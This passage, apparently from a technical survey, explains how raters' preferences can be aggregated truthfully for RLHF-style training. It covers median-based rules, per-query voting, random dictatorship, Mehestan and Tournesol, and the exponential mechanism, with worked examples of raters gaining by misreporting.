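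They also suggest rescaling the dimensions before computing the geometric median, which weakens the pull along polarised dimensions. With the right rescaling, honesty becomes optimal in the limit for a voter whose priorities among the dimensions are known. They leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists and how to compute it.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

A reward model that adds up weighted features is also defined by a list of numbers, so a developer could combine raters' weights with a coordinate-wise median. But raters who label pairs of answers don't report their weights, and they care about the trained model's behaviour, not the weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues address both problems with their Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which a rater's labels are most probable.

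Suppose there are k raters, each of whom labels n pairs, and every answer has d known features. The method works as follows:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to each rater's labels separately, to estimate that rater's d weights.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate. Its radius is about √((d + log(k/δ))/n), so that with probability at least 1 − δ all k sets contain the weights behind the raters' labels. The set is narrow for features that often differed between the two answers in a pair and wide for features that seldom did.
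3. Choose one list of weights from each rater's set and take the median of each weight. Do this for every possible choice, and collect all the resulting medians.
4. Rate each policy by the lowest expected reward it gets under any of these medians.
5. Select the policy with the highest rating.

Suppose the only feature is sarcasm, and the policy can set its average anywhere from −1 to 1. Three raters have estimated weights of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. If each estimate could be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the possible medians run from 0.1 to 0.3. More sarcasm is better under all of them, so the policy sets the average to 1. If each estimate could be off by up to 0.3, the possible medians run from −0.1 to 0.5. Any average other than 0 could then have a negative reward, so the policy sets it to 0.

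The second rater can exploit this caution. Suppose her true weight is 0.2 and the uncertainty is 0.3. If she labels as though her weight were 2, the possible medians range from 0.1 to 0.7. The policy then sets sarcasm to 1, and her utility rises from 0 to 0.2. The method is therefore only approximately strategy-proof.

### The guarantees

Theorem 4.1 limits how much rater i can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. With probability at least 1 − δ,

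gain ≤ c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

The constant c does not depend on the number of labels, so four times as many labels per rater halve the limit. The coverage factor κᵢ measures how well her comparisons cover the features that some policy could use heavily:

κᵢ = max over policies of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z)

Here z is the list of average feature values under a policy, and Σᵢ is the average of xxᵀ over her comparisons, where x is the difference between the two answers' features. In the sarcasm example, κᵢ is 1 if the two answers in every pair differ by one unit of sarcasm. If the answers differ by one unit in only one pair in a hundred and don't differ in the rest, κᵢ is 10, and she must label a hundred times as many pairs to get the same limit.

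Every policy matters for κᵢ because the other raters could steer the method towards any of them. If honesty only has to be optimal when everyone else is honest, rater i's comparisons only need to cover the policy that results from honest labels.

The constant c can be large. According to the appendix, it grows with

2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)

where LB is the largest reward an answer can have under the assumed limits on features and weights. This expression is about 5 when LB is 1, 150 when it is 5 and 22,000 when it is 10. It grows so fast because a large reward gap and an even larger one produce almost the same labels.

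Theorem 4.2 concerns the loss of average utility compared with the best policy when all raters are honest. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with constants c₁ and c₂,

loss ≤ c₁√(d log(k/δ)/k) + c₂ · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

The c₁ term is meant to account for the difference between the median and the mean of the raters' weights, and the c₂ term accounts for errors in estimating those weights. The factor κ* is the coverage of the best policy in the comparisons from the rater whose comparisons cover it worst.

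If the developer goes from 10 raters to 100 and each labels the same number of pairs as before, the c₁ part falls to roughly a third, but the c₂ part grows about tenfold. To keep the c₂ part steady, each rater would have to label a hundred times as many pairs, which is a thousand times as many labels in total. The factor k may be too pessimistic. With a single feature it is unnecessary, because a median can't move further than the largest change in any one report.

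The method still needs enough labels from each person to estimate their weights. Noothigattu and colleagues decided against fitting a separate function for each reviewer because each writes so few reviews.

### A majority vote on each feature

Both theorems assume that the policies' average feature values fill a rectangular box. With two features, the developer can combine any amount of warmth within one range with any amount of sourcing within another. The assumption rules out the case behind the 1/k limit on strategy-proof methods, in which each answer has its own feature and more of one feature means less of another.

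If the set of achievable feature values is a box, the developer can set each feature without affecting the others. The best policy gives a feature its highest possible value if the median weight on it is positive and its lowest if the median is negative, whatever the median's size. If the weights are known exactly and the number of raters is odd, the method is therefore a majority vote on each feature, where each rater votes for more of it or less. A rater can change her vote only by reporting the opposite of what she prefers, so the method is exactly strategy-proof.

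This also means the rule ignores intensity. Suppose three raters have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −1 on sarcasm. The median is 0.1, so the policy sets sarcasm to 1, and the raters' utilities add up to −0.8. Setting sarcasm to −1 would give a total of 0.8. Adding up the weights would lead to −1 if everyone were honest, but either of the first two raters could reverse that by claiming a weight of 1.

Adding raters does not solve the problem. If two thirds of the raters have a weight of 0.1 and one third have −1, the median is 0.1 and the mean is about −0.27. The policy sets sarcasm to 1 and gives an average utility of −0.27, while the opposite policy would give 0.27. This loss of 0.53 is the same for three raters as for three million, even though the c₁ part of the limit in Theorem 4.2 shrinks towards zero as raters are added.

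The error is in Lemma A.2 in the preprint's appendix. The lemma assumes that raters' weights are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution, in which extreme values are about as rare as on a bell curve or rarer. It states that the median approaches the mean as raters are added. Weights of 0.1 and −1 in these proportions meet the assumption, as any distribution with a limited range does, yet the median stays 0.37 above the mean. The proof assumes that far fewer than half of the raters have weights exceeding the mean by a given amount, but here two thirds exceed it by 0.37.

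The lemma's conclusion does hold for a bell curve, where the median and the mean coincide and many raters lie close to both. In a box, the median and the mean of each weight only need to have the same sign. The method goes wrong when a majority mildly wants more of a feature and a minority strongly wants less, or the reverse. This could easily happen with jokes that most raters find slightly amusing and a few find deeply hurtful.

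Such a minority also means that exaggeration can do harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater whose strategy is optimal whatever the others do never reverses the sign of a weight, though she may exaggerate its size. They argue that this exaggeration can only help, because it keeps estimation errors from hiding the sign of the median. But if the third rater in the earlier example has a weight of −1 instead of −0.3, the second rater's exaggeration still raises sarcasm from 0 to 1, and average utility falls from 0 to −0.13.

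### When the features do not fill a box

Without the box, the size of the median weights matters again, and so does exaggeration. In the earlier example of false labels, answer a has ½ of warmth and ½ of sourcing, while answer b has ¾ of warmth and no sourcing. Here, the developer takes the median of each weight and selects the answer with the higher reward.

| | Weight on warmth | Weight on sourcing | Value of a | Value of b |
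|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Median weights | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Median weights if rater 1 claims 2 for warmth | 2 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

With honest weights, answer a wins. Rater 1 slightly prefers b and gets it by doubling her weight on warmth. She gains 0.05, while the other two raters lose a total of 0.80.

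The box is a demanding assumption. For a policy to reach a given corner, every prompt must have an answer with that corner's combination of highest and lowest available feature values. With ten features there are 1,024 corners, so every prompt needs an answer for each one. The assumption can fail with only two features, such as brevity and the number of sources discussed, because a single short sentence can't discuss ten sources.

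## Voting separately on each query and drawing a rater at random

A majority vote on each feature is truthful only if the developer can combine the features freely. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead hold the vote on each query, meaning a prompt with two possible answers. The developer can settle one query without affecting the next, even if warmer answers are always less well sourced.

### The impact of a model

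Raters' utilities are again weighted sums of known features. For a query z, let α_z list the differences between the first answer's features and the second's. A rater with weights θₙ prefers the first answer by a gap of α_z·θₙ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the model gives the first answer with probability p_z, its impact vector is

ψ = average over queries of (p_z − ½)α_z

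The average weights each query by how often users ask it. Rater n's welfare is θₙ·ψ, their expected gain over a model that tosses a coin on every query. Two models with the same impact give every rater the same welfare, even if they answer individual queries differently.

Suppose users ask two queries equally often. In query 1, the first answer has 2 more units of warmth than the second but 2 fewer of sourcing. In query 2, the first answer has 2 more units of both. The impact on warmth is p₁ + p₂ − 1 and the impact on sourcing is p₂ − p₁. Each impact can be as high as 1, but they can't both be 1 at once, so the possible impacts form a diamond instead of a box.

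| | Weights (warmth, sourcing) | Gap on query 1 | Gap on query 2 | Ideal impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1) | 2 | 6 | (1, 0) |
| Ben | (1, 3) | −4 | 8 | (0, 1) |
| Cara | (−3, 1) | −8 | −4 | (−1, 0) |

The raters' weights add up to (0, 5), so the impact with the highest total welfare is (0, 1). It gives Ann a welfare of 1, Ben 3 and Cara 1. But if the developer adds up reported weights, Ann can claim a weight of 10 on warmth. The sum becomes (8, 5), the model gives the first answer to both queries, and the impact is (1, 0). Ann's welfare rises to 2, and total welfare falls from 5 to 0.

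### The menu principle

In the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a truthful rule gave Ben his favourite from a menu that Ann's report determined. Lemma 2 of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which follows 1990 work by Barberà and Peleg, extends this to impacts. A rule is strategy-proof if and only if it always gives each rater their favourite impact from a menu that the other raters' reports determine.

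As with Ben's menu, a strategy-proof rule must give each honest rater the impact they like best among those they could bring about by varying their report. Otherwise, they would gain by lying. Any rule that does this is strategy-proof, because a false report can only lead to another item on the same menu, which the rater likes no better. Adding up weights is not strategy-proof, because (1, 0) is on Ann's menu but her honest report leads to (0, 1), which she likes less.

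Designing a rule is difficult because a single impact has to be every rater's favourite from their own menu. Nobody has explicitly described all the rules that achieve this for people who maximise expected utility, even for lotteries over a short list of options.

The lemma still allows a rule to respond to intensities. Suppose the developer draws one rater and delivers that rater's favourite impact from the largest circle that fits inside the diamond. If the developer draws Ann, her favourite is (0.63, 0.32), the point of the circle furthest in the direction of her weights. The model then gives the first answer to query 1 with a probability of 66% and to query 2 with a probability of 97%, because she cares three times as much about query 2. If she misstated that ratio, she would get a worse point on the circle. But the circle excludes the diamond's corners, so Ann's welfare is 1.58 instead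 of 2, and the rule isn't unanimous.

### A vote on each query

Voting by issues counts which answer each rater prefers on each query and ignores how strongly they prefer it. A rater's report counts as a vote of +1 on a query if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. A function f_z turns the votes on query z into a number from −1 to 1, and the model gives the first answer with probability (1 + f_z)/2. Changing a vote from −1 to +1 must never lower f_z, and if all raters prefer the same answer, the model must always give that answer.

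Theorem 2 states that every such rule is strategy-proof and unanimous. The proof writes a rater's welfare as

½ × average over queries of f_z × (the rater's gap on z)

The rater affects this average only through their votes. If their gap on a query is positive, they want f_z to be as high as possible, so their best vote is +1. If the gap is negative, their best vote is −1. An honest report casts the best vote on every query.

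With majority votes, the second answer wins query 1 with votes from Ben and Cara, and the first answer wins query 2 with votes from Ann and Ben. The impact is (0, 1) again, but now Ann's claim of 10 on warmth changes nothing, because both of her gaps were already positive. Pretending to dislike sourcing could only turn one of her votes against the answer she prefers. The developer can also set a different threshold for each query. A safety-related query could require two thirds of the votes to move away from a cautious default, while a query about style needs only a simple majority.

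The median rules for a single number also amount to separate votes. To find the median length, the developer could hold a majority vote on "at most 5 sentences", another on "at most 6", and so on. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) attributes this description of the rules to Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti. Any group of raters large enough to pass "at most 6" must also be large enough to pass "at most 7", or the results could contradict each other. The answers to separate two-answer queries cannot contradict each other, so each query can have its own voting rule.

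Raters can't vote on every query users will ask, so the developer must predict most votes from estimated weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave this estimation out of their analysis, but it gives raters a reason to exaggerate again. Suppose a rater prefers one kind of answer by a gap of 0.2 and labels 57 pairs that all pose the same choice. If she labels according to the Bradley–Terry model, there is about a 22% chance that most of her labels favor the other kind and the developer records the opposite vote. She can remove that risk by exaggerating her preference, choosing the kind she prefers every time.

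### Turning the lottery into one model

Random dictatorship draws rater n with a fixed probability λₙ and deploys that rater's favorite model. It belongs to the same family, with f_z equal to the λ-weighted average of the votes. Drawing a new rater for each query, rather than one rater for all queries, doesn't change anyone's expected welfare.

Theorem 3 shows that a single model can implement this lottery, so there is no need to fine-tune a separate model for each rater and pick one at random. With equal chances for Ann, Ben and Cara, the lottery gives the first answer a third of the time on query 1 and two thirds of the time on query 2. A Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 0 on warmth and about 0.35 on sourcing produces exactly these probabilities.

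When there are more queries than features, one model usually cannot match every probability, but it can still match the impact. Suppose two queries are equally common and their answers differ only in sarcasm, by 1 unit in the first and 3 in the second. If 70% of raters like sarcasm, random dictatorship gives the more sarcastic answer 70% of the time on both. A model with a weight of about 0.35 on sarcasm gives it 59% of the time on the first query and 74% on the second. The average amount of sarcasm is the same, so every rater is as well off as under random dictatorship.

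The developer can find these weights by fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the vote shares, as in pooled RLHF. The model must again answer with the fitted probabilities. Different weights lead to different impacts if the queries vary in every feature, and every impact in the interior of the feasible set has weights that produce it. This also covers majority votes on each query. An impact on the boundary requires infinite weights, so the developer can only approximate it. In the two-query example, this happens whenever all raters agree on one of the queries.

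### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Majority voting on each query seems to contradict Hylland's theorem that random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof and unanimous rule. Suppose each of three raters prefers the first answer on all but one of three queries, and the exception is different for each rater. Majority voting then selects the first answer on all three queries. No rater favours that combination most, so random dictatorship never selects it.

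The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences over the options. With two queries, there are four combinations of answers and 24 ways to rank them. If a rater's utilities add up across queries, only eight of these rankings are possible, because a rater who most likes the combination with the first answer to both queries must least like the one with the second answer to both. Any three of the four utilities then also determine the fourth. Lederer distinguishes limits on rankings from limits on the utilities behind them, and adding utilities across queries imposes both.

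Wojtowicz and colleagues make the same point about two other theorems that leave only random dictatorships. Gibbard's theorem covers unrestricted rankings. A theorem that Dutta, Peters and Sen proved in 2002 covers people who have one ideal point in a convex set and strictly curved trade-offs around it, whereas linear preferences have straight trade-offs.

The limit of 1/k on the approximation ratio needs a different explanation, because Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it with linear utilities too. Their proof uses a single prompt with at least four answers, each with its own feature, so linear utilities still allow raters to rank the answers in any order. With only two answers per query, the limit does not hold for three or more raters. If we set each rater's utility to zero at their worst possible outcome, a coin toss on each query gives them, on average, half the utility of their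 best outcome. Tossing coins therefore guarantees at least half of the best total welfare, and no rater's report affects the result.

*Separate votes stop being truthful, or stop being possible, under several realistic conditions:*

- *Prompts have more than two answers.* A language model can answer a prompt in countless ways. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no answer satisfies all three votes. Drawing a rater and using their favourite answer still works.
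- *Raters care about combinations.* A rater who mainly wants two versions of the same question to get matching answers may gain by voting against her own preference on one of them, like the rater who wanted as many sources as paragraphs.
- *Queries share a budget.* A developer who can afford thorough research for only half of all queries may be unable to carry out every vote.

Economists have also studied when truthful rules for several issues must split into a separate rule for each issue, including in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023). In this setting, truthful rules need not split if unanimity isn't required. In the circle rule, for example, how much Ann cares about query 2 affects the answer to query 1.

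### The cost when a few people care strongly

Voting separately on each query ignores intensities as completely as voting on features does. Proposition 3 shows how much worse this can make the outcome under random dictatorship. Suppose ten raters face the two queries about warmth and sourcing. One rater has weights of 9 on warmth and 0.5 on sourcing, and the other nine have weights of −1 and 0.5. All ten want more sourcing, but the first rater wants more warmth while the others want less, and the first cares nine times as much about warmth as each of the others.

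| Rule | Impact | First rater | Each other rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Random dictatorship | (−0.8, 0) | −7.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Majority vote on each query | (−1, 0) | −9 | 1 | 0 |

The best impact ignores warmth and makes everyone slightly better off. Random dictatorship mostly follows the other nine raters, whose small gains only offset the first rater's loss, so total welfare is no better than with coin tosses. If the first rater's weight on warmth were 10, the total would be worse than with coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any fixed probabilities λ, there are preferences under which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare.

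This result depends on measuring welfare relative to a coin toss, which makes the first rater's utility negative. If we instead measure each rater's utility relative to their worst possible outcome, random dictatorship achieves a total of 18, which is 78% of the 23 achieved by the best impact. On that scale, random dictatorship with k equally likely raters always achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare, because each rater gets their ideal model with probability 1/k. Someone who thinks a model should at least beat a coin toss for the group will find the coin-toss measure more informative.

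Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the loss by the average distance between raters' weights and the group's average weights, so the loss is small when raters have similar weights.

A developer could protect the first rater by maximising total welfare subject to a floor for each rater, such as the welfare they would get from coin tosses. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out how to do this, but the rule uses reported intensities, so raters can gain by exaggerating. In the example, everyone gets 0.5 if all reports are honest. If the first rater claims a weight of 20 on warmth, the best impact that meets the floors becomes (⅓, ⅔). Her true welfare rises to 3.33, and everyone else's falls to 0.

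### Losses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices to estimate the loss from random dictatorship. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. In the food data, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue chose between possible recipients of donations. Moral Machine contains choices about whom to save in trolley problems. Community Alignment contains more than 200,000 comparisons of language model responses by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses.

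They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, treated the queries in each dataset as the ones a model would face, and gave each person an equal chance of being the dictator. For Community Alignment, they first reduced the response text to 15 features. The last column of the table comes from a separate check of how well the fitted weights predict held-out choices. For Moral Machine, this check used only 200 annotators.

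| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

A loss of 26% means that random dictatorship achieves 74% of the best possible improvement over coin tosses. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80–20 split. If every query split people this way and everyone cared equally, random dictatorship would follow the minority 20% of the time and lose 40% of the possible improvement. The loss in Community Alignment is smaller, as we would expect if margins vary, because lopsided queries contribute more to the total improvement.

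If everyone's preferences were equally intense, a majority vote on each query would lose no total welfare. Majority voting is also as strategy-proof as random dictatorship, so it would have been a natural comparison, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not include it. They found that welfare varied least between people under random dictatorship when choice precision was high, meaning that people nearly always pick the answer they prefer. Some Community Alignment annotators were still worse off under random dictatorship than with coin tosses, as were some under pooled RLHF and under the policy with the highest total welfare.

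In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature was good or bad but differed on how much it mattered. The loss was still larger in the food data than in Community Alignment, where people disagreed more about whether a feature was good or bad. Two people who both want to help poor neighbourhoods and keep journeys short can still vote differently on a query where they have to choose between those goals.

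None of the datasets comes close to the extreme disagreement behind Proposition 3. However, the percentages depend on how well the fitted weights capture intensity, which the Bradley–Terry model infers from the consistency of choices. In Moral Machine, the weights predict choices only slightly better than a coin toss, so its 41.8% is the least reliable of the four percentages.

### Features, queries and weights

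People's utilities may not be linear in the features a researcher chooses. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding a squared term for each feature, which improved both measures of fit only in the kidney data. If people's utilities did include these terms, a developer who used the linear model to maximise total welfare would lose at most 4% of it in any of the four datasets.

That test cannot detect a missing feature. If raters care about something that the features leave out, a vote predicted from their weights may be the opposite of the one they would cast. The guarantees also assume that training does not change the features. They apply exactly if the developer trains only a final layer on a fixed representation, but only approximately if fine-tuning changes the representation too.

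The single model that replaces the lottery also depends on the mix of queries. In the sarcasm example, if the first query grew from half of all traffic to 90%, the lottery would still give the sarcastic answer 70% of the time and would produce an average of 0.84 units of sarcasm. The model fitted to the old mix would produce only 0.75, so the raters who like sarcasm would get less of it than they would under the lottery. A developer who took a fresh vote on each new query would avoid this.

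Finally, someone has to choose the probabilities λ. Raters do best by reporting honestly whatever the probabilities are, even if they don't know them, as long as the probabilities don't depend on the reports. A filter that drops annotators who disagree with the rest breaks this condition, so a rater with an unusual opinion may have to hide it on some queries to keep her influence on the others. In pooled RLHF, a rater's λ is her share of the labels, so whoever recruits the raters and assigns the work decides how much each rater counts.

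## Limiting how much one rater can change

Random dictatorship and separate votes leave raters nothing to gain from lying, but neither accounts for how strongly they feel. A developer who wants intensities to count can settle for keeping the gain from lying small. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a small gain may not be worth the trouble. To lie well, a rater must find out what the others will report, work out the best lie and risk exposure.

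### Lipschitz resilience

Allouah and colleagues put a cap on each rater's effect. A scoring rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing a rater with voting weight w never changes any item's score by more than

L × w

Replacing an honest report with a false one is equivalent to removing one report and adding another, so it changes a score by at most 2Lw. If a rater's loss equals the distance between the resulting score and the score she thinks is right, lying gains her at most 2Lw on any item, so the rule is approximately strategy-proof.

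One rater can move the mean to any value if the scale has no upper or lower limit. Limiting the scale to 0 to 10 doesn't help much if she is the only person who scored the item.

One rater can also change the median by a large amount. If fifty raters give an item 0 and fifty give it 10, the next rater's score becomes the median. If only one person has scored an item, the median is that person's score, so a dishonest rater can look for items that no honest rater has scored.

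### A median with a default

Allouah and colleagues replace the median with what they call the quadratically regularised median. It is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + w₁|z − θ₁| + … + wₙ|z − θₙ|

where θᵢ is rater i's score and wᵢ is that rater's weight. Without the first term, this is the ordinary weighted median. The first term pulls the result towards a default score of 0. Unless the result coincides with somebody's score, it satisfies

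z/L = total weight of raters above z − total weight of raters below z

Adding a rater of weight w changes the right-hand side by at most w, so z moves by at most Lw. In the table, L = 0.1, every rater has weight 1, and ties in the ordinary median resolve towards 0.

| Reports | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| One rater gives 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Twenty raters give 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Fifty raters give 5 | 5 | 5 |
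| Fifty give 0 and fifty give 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus one more who gives 10 | 10 | 0.1 |

With n equally weighted raters, this rule gives the ordinary median of their scores and n + 1 fixed votes at −nL, −(n − 2)L and so on up to nL. For three raters and L = 0.1, the fixed votes are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. On a fixed common scale, the rule is therefore one of Moulin's, and raters gain nothing by lying if they only want the result to be close to their true score.

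### Raters who use different scales

In practice, raters use the same scale in different ways and score different items. Allouah and colleagues illustrate this with four items whose true values are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Two groups of raters of equal size agree on these values but express them differently, and each group skips one item.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
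| Group 2 reports | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Group 1, stretched to 0–1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| Group 2, stretched to 0–1 | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Group 1, after shifting | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | |
| Group 2, after shifting | | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Stretching each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 isn't enough. Averaging the stretched scores gives 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, which makes the gap between B and C about four times the gap between A and B, when it is really twice as large. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable rules that rescale each rater's scores independently cannot always recover preferences that all raters share.

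Their own method, Mehestan, works in four steps:

1. Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare how far apart two raters place the same pair of items, and use these ratios to bring everyone's scores to a common unit.
3. Compare how high two raters place the same items, and shift their scores towards each other.
4. Take the regularised median for each item.

In the example, both groups place B and C 0.67 apart after the first step, so the second step changes nothing. The third step moves group 1 down by a sixth and group 2 up by a sixth, which restores the true proportions.

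The second and third steps average many comparisons between raters, and a single rater could distort an ordinary average. Mehestan therefore moves extreme values to the edge of a window before averaging. The window widens as the number of comparisons grows, until the result equals the ordinary mean. Errors from different steps can add up, so each step uses a cap of L/7 to keep the total within L.

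A tight cap requires many raters. Mehestan is sure to recover shared preferences if any two raters have scored at least two common items differently, and if the number of raters per item exceeds

(8/L) × (largest true gap / smallest true gap)²

For the four items and L = 0.1, this is 80 × 16 = 1,280 raters per item. Fewer may be enough in practice.

A rater's scores now also affect how Mehestan rescales everyone's scores, so the strategy-proofness of the regularised median does not carry over. Allouah and colleagues leave open how strategy-proof Mehestan is.

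The experiments with Mehestan used simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Each voter used their own scale, and half the voters skipped the best fifth of the items while the other half skipped the worst fifth. Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters scored enough items, but the median of individually stretched scores did not. When each voter scored very few items, the median did better than Mehestan because too few voters had scored the same items.

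In a second test, malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every item, while honest voters scored about 8% of the items. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood the attack much better than Mehestan without a cap, and the cap reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. Because the attackers' scores were random, the results may not hold for raters who choose false scores in response to the other reports.

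### Tournesol

Volunteers on the platform Tournesol compare pairs of YouTube videos and indicate how strongly they would recommend one over the other. The platform's white paper, *Tournesol* (2021), describes an earlier method that computed scores from the ratings of verified contributors. Since September 2023, Tournesol has used a pipeline that *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) describes.

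The pipeline fits a generalised Bradley–Terry model to each user's comparisons. An adapted version of Mehestan then puts the resulting scores on a common scale, using up to 100 of the most active trusted users as the reference. A variant of the regularised median with L = 0.1 combines the users' scores, and the platform displays the result on a scale from −100 to 100. In this last step, a user with a voting weight of 1 can move a video's displayed score by at most 10 points.

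By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. The average video had appeared in about eleven comparisons, some possibly by the same user, so a median without a default would have been easy to manipulate. Hoang and colleagues report that several active users welcomed the new method, but did not survey users.

Tournesol still appeared to be running in 2026. Its page on Mozilla's add-on site showed 1,707 users of the Firefox extension in May. Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension*, a third-party listing, shows over 4,000 users for the Chrome version and a release, 3.11.0, dated 3 February 2026. Neither user count measures how many people still compare videos.

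### The exponential mechanism

Capping scores does little to limit a rater's influence if the developer selects the highest-scoring item. If A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.40, a rater who can move B's score by 0.1 can decide which of them is selected.

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, avoid such jumps by limiting each participant's effect on the outcome itself. Their exponential mechanism draws an option at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the total score. If raters give scores between 0 and 1, the probability of an option with total score q is proportional to

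exp(εq/2)

A rater can change any total by at most 1, so she can change this expression by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). Each option's probability is its expression divided by the sum of the expressions over all options, and that sum also changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/2). So no probability can change by a factor of more than exp(ε).

If a rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, she can gain at most exp(ε) − 1 by lying. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) uses the simpler limit 2ε, which holds when ε is at most 1. The same property protects privacy, because the outcome reveals little about any one person's report.

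The drawback is that the choice is almost random for small groups. With Ann, Ben and Cara's scores divided by 10 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 1 for the terse answer, 2.1 for the balanced one and 2 for the detailed one, so their chances of being chosen are 32%, 34% and 34%.

Large groups do better. With m options, the total of the selected option falls short of the best by at most

(2/ε) ln(m/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 106 points. That guarantees nothing to 100 raters, whose totals can't exceed 100, but among 10,000 raters it is only about 1% of the largest possible total.

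*Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) raises the more basic objection that if no report makes much difference, every report is approximately optimal, whether honest or not. Lying can even be slightly better for a rater than honesty, whatever the other raters do, and can lead to a worse result for the group.

Nissim and colleagues' remedy is to occasionally replace the exponential mechanism with a procedure that punishes lying. Suppose a government will fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person will then attend their favourite of the two. If it funds the pair with the highest total score, someone may rank their second choice last to help their first choice. Under the remedy, the government usually chooses the pair with the exponential mechanism, but occasionally draws a pair at random and assigns each person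 to whichever of the two they ranked higher. Anyone who swapped their second and third choices is then assigned to the one they like less if those two are drawn.

The gain from lying shrinks as the group grows, but the second procedure's drawback does not, so a large group rarely needs that procedure. It works because each person attends their own programme. Raters who share one trained model have no such individual outcome, so the developer would have to create one, for instance by sometimes giving each rater access to whichever of two randomly drawn models they scored higher.

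Huang and Kannan (2012) show in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* that the exponential mechanism can be made exactly truthful if the aim is to maximise social welfare. Their version generalises the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which relies on payments.

### The same formula in RLHF

The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model is usually β times the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's outputs. Here π₀(y) is the probability of output y under the starting model, or reference policy, and π(y) is its probability after training. When the average reward minus this penalty is as high as possible, moving a little probability from one output to another must not help, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every output. The ideal policy is therefore

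π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exponential mechanism, except that the options start with the reference policy's probabilities instead of equal ones.

The following bound is a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose r(y) is the average of k raters' scores for output y, each between 0 and 1. One rater can change r(y) by at most 1/k, which changes exp(r(y)/β) by a factor of at most exp(1/(kβ)). The same limit applies to Z. One rater can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most

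exp(2/(kβ))

| Raters k | Penalty β | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 786 |

Even if each rater can change the policy only slightly, raters can change it a lot if they all exaggerate. For example, suppose 100 raters score two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with β = 0.1. Sixty raters prefer A by 0.1, and forty prefer B by 1. With honest scores, the average favours B by 0.34, and the policy gives A 3.2% of the time. If one of the sixty claims to prefer A by 1, this rises to 3.5%, and her expected gain is only 0.0003. If all sixty do so, the policy gives A 88% of the time, and the forty lose far more in total than the sixty gain.

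Several features of real training break the bound:

- *Few raters score each answer.* With three scores per answer, k is only 3.
- *The reward is not an average of bounded scores.* A reward model fitted to comparisons has no fixed range, and one rater's labels also affect its predictions for answers nobody has rated.
- *The developer may rescale the reward.* Multiplying it by 5 before training raises the factor of 1.22 to 2.7.
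- *Training may run in rounds.* If each round's model becomes the next round's reference policy and the same raters score every round, the factors multiply. Five rounds at 1.22 also give 2.7.
- *The model may not follow the ideal policy.* Training only approximates it, and a developer who always serves the most probable answer brings back the sudden jumps that the random draw avoids.

### Coalitions and multiple accounts

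Raters who coordinate can change the result by more than the cap on any one rater. Under an L-Lipschitz resilient rule, F raters of weight 1 can together move a score by up to F × L. Under the exponential mechanism, Pai and Roth show that a coalition of c people can change probabilities by a factor of up to exp(cε). Exactly strategy-proof rules generally offer no guarantee against coalitions.

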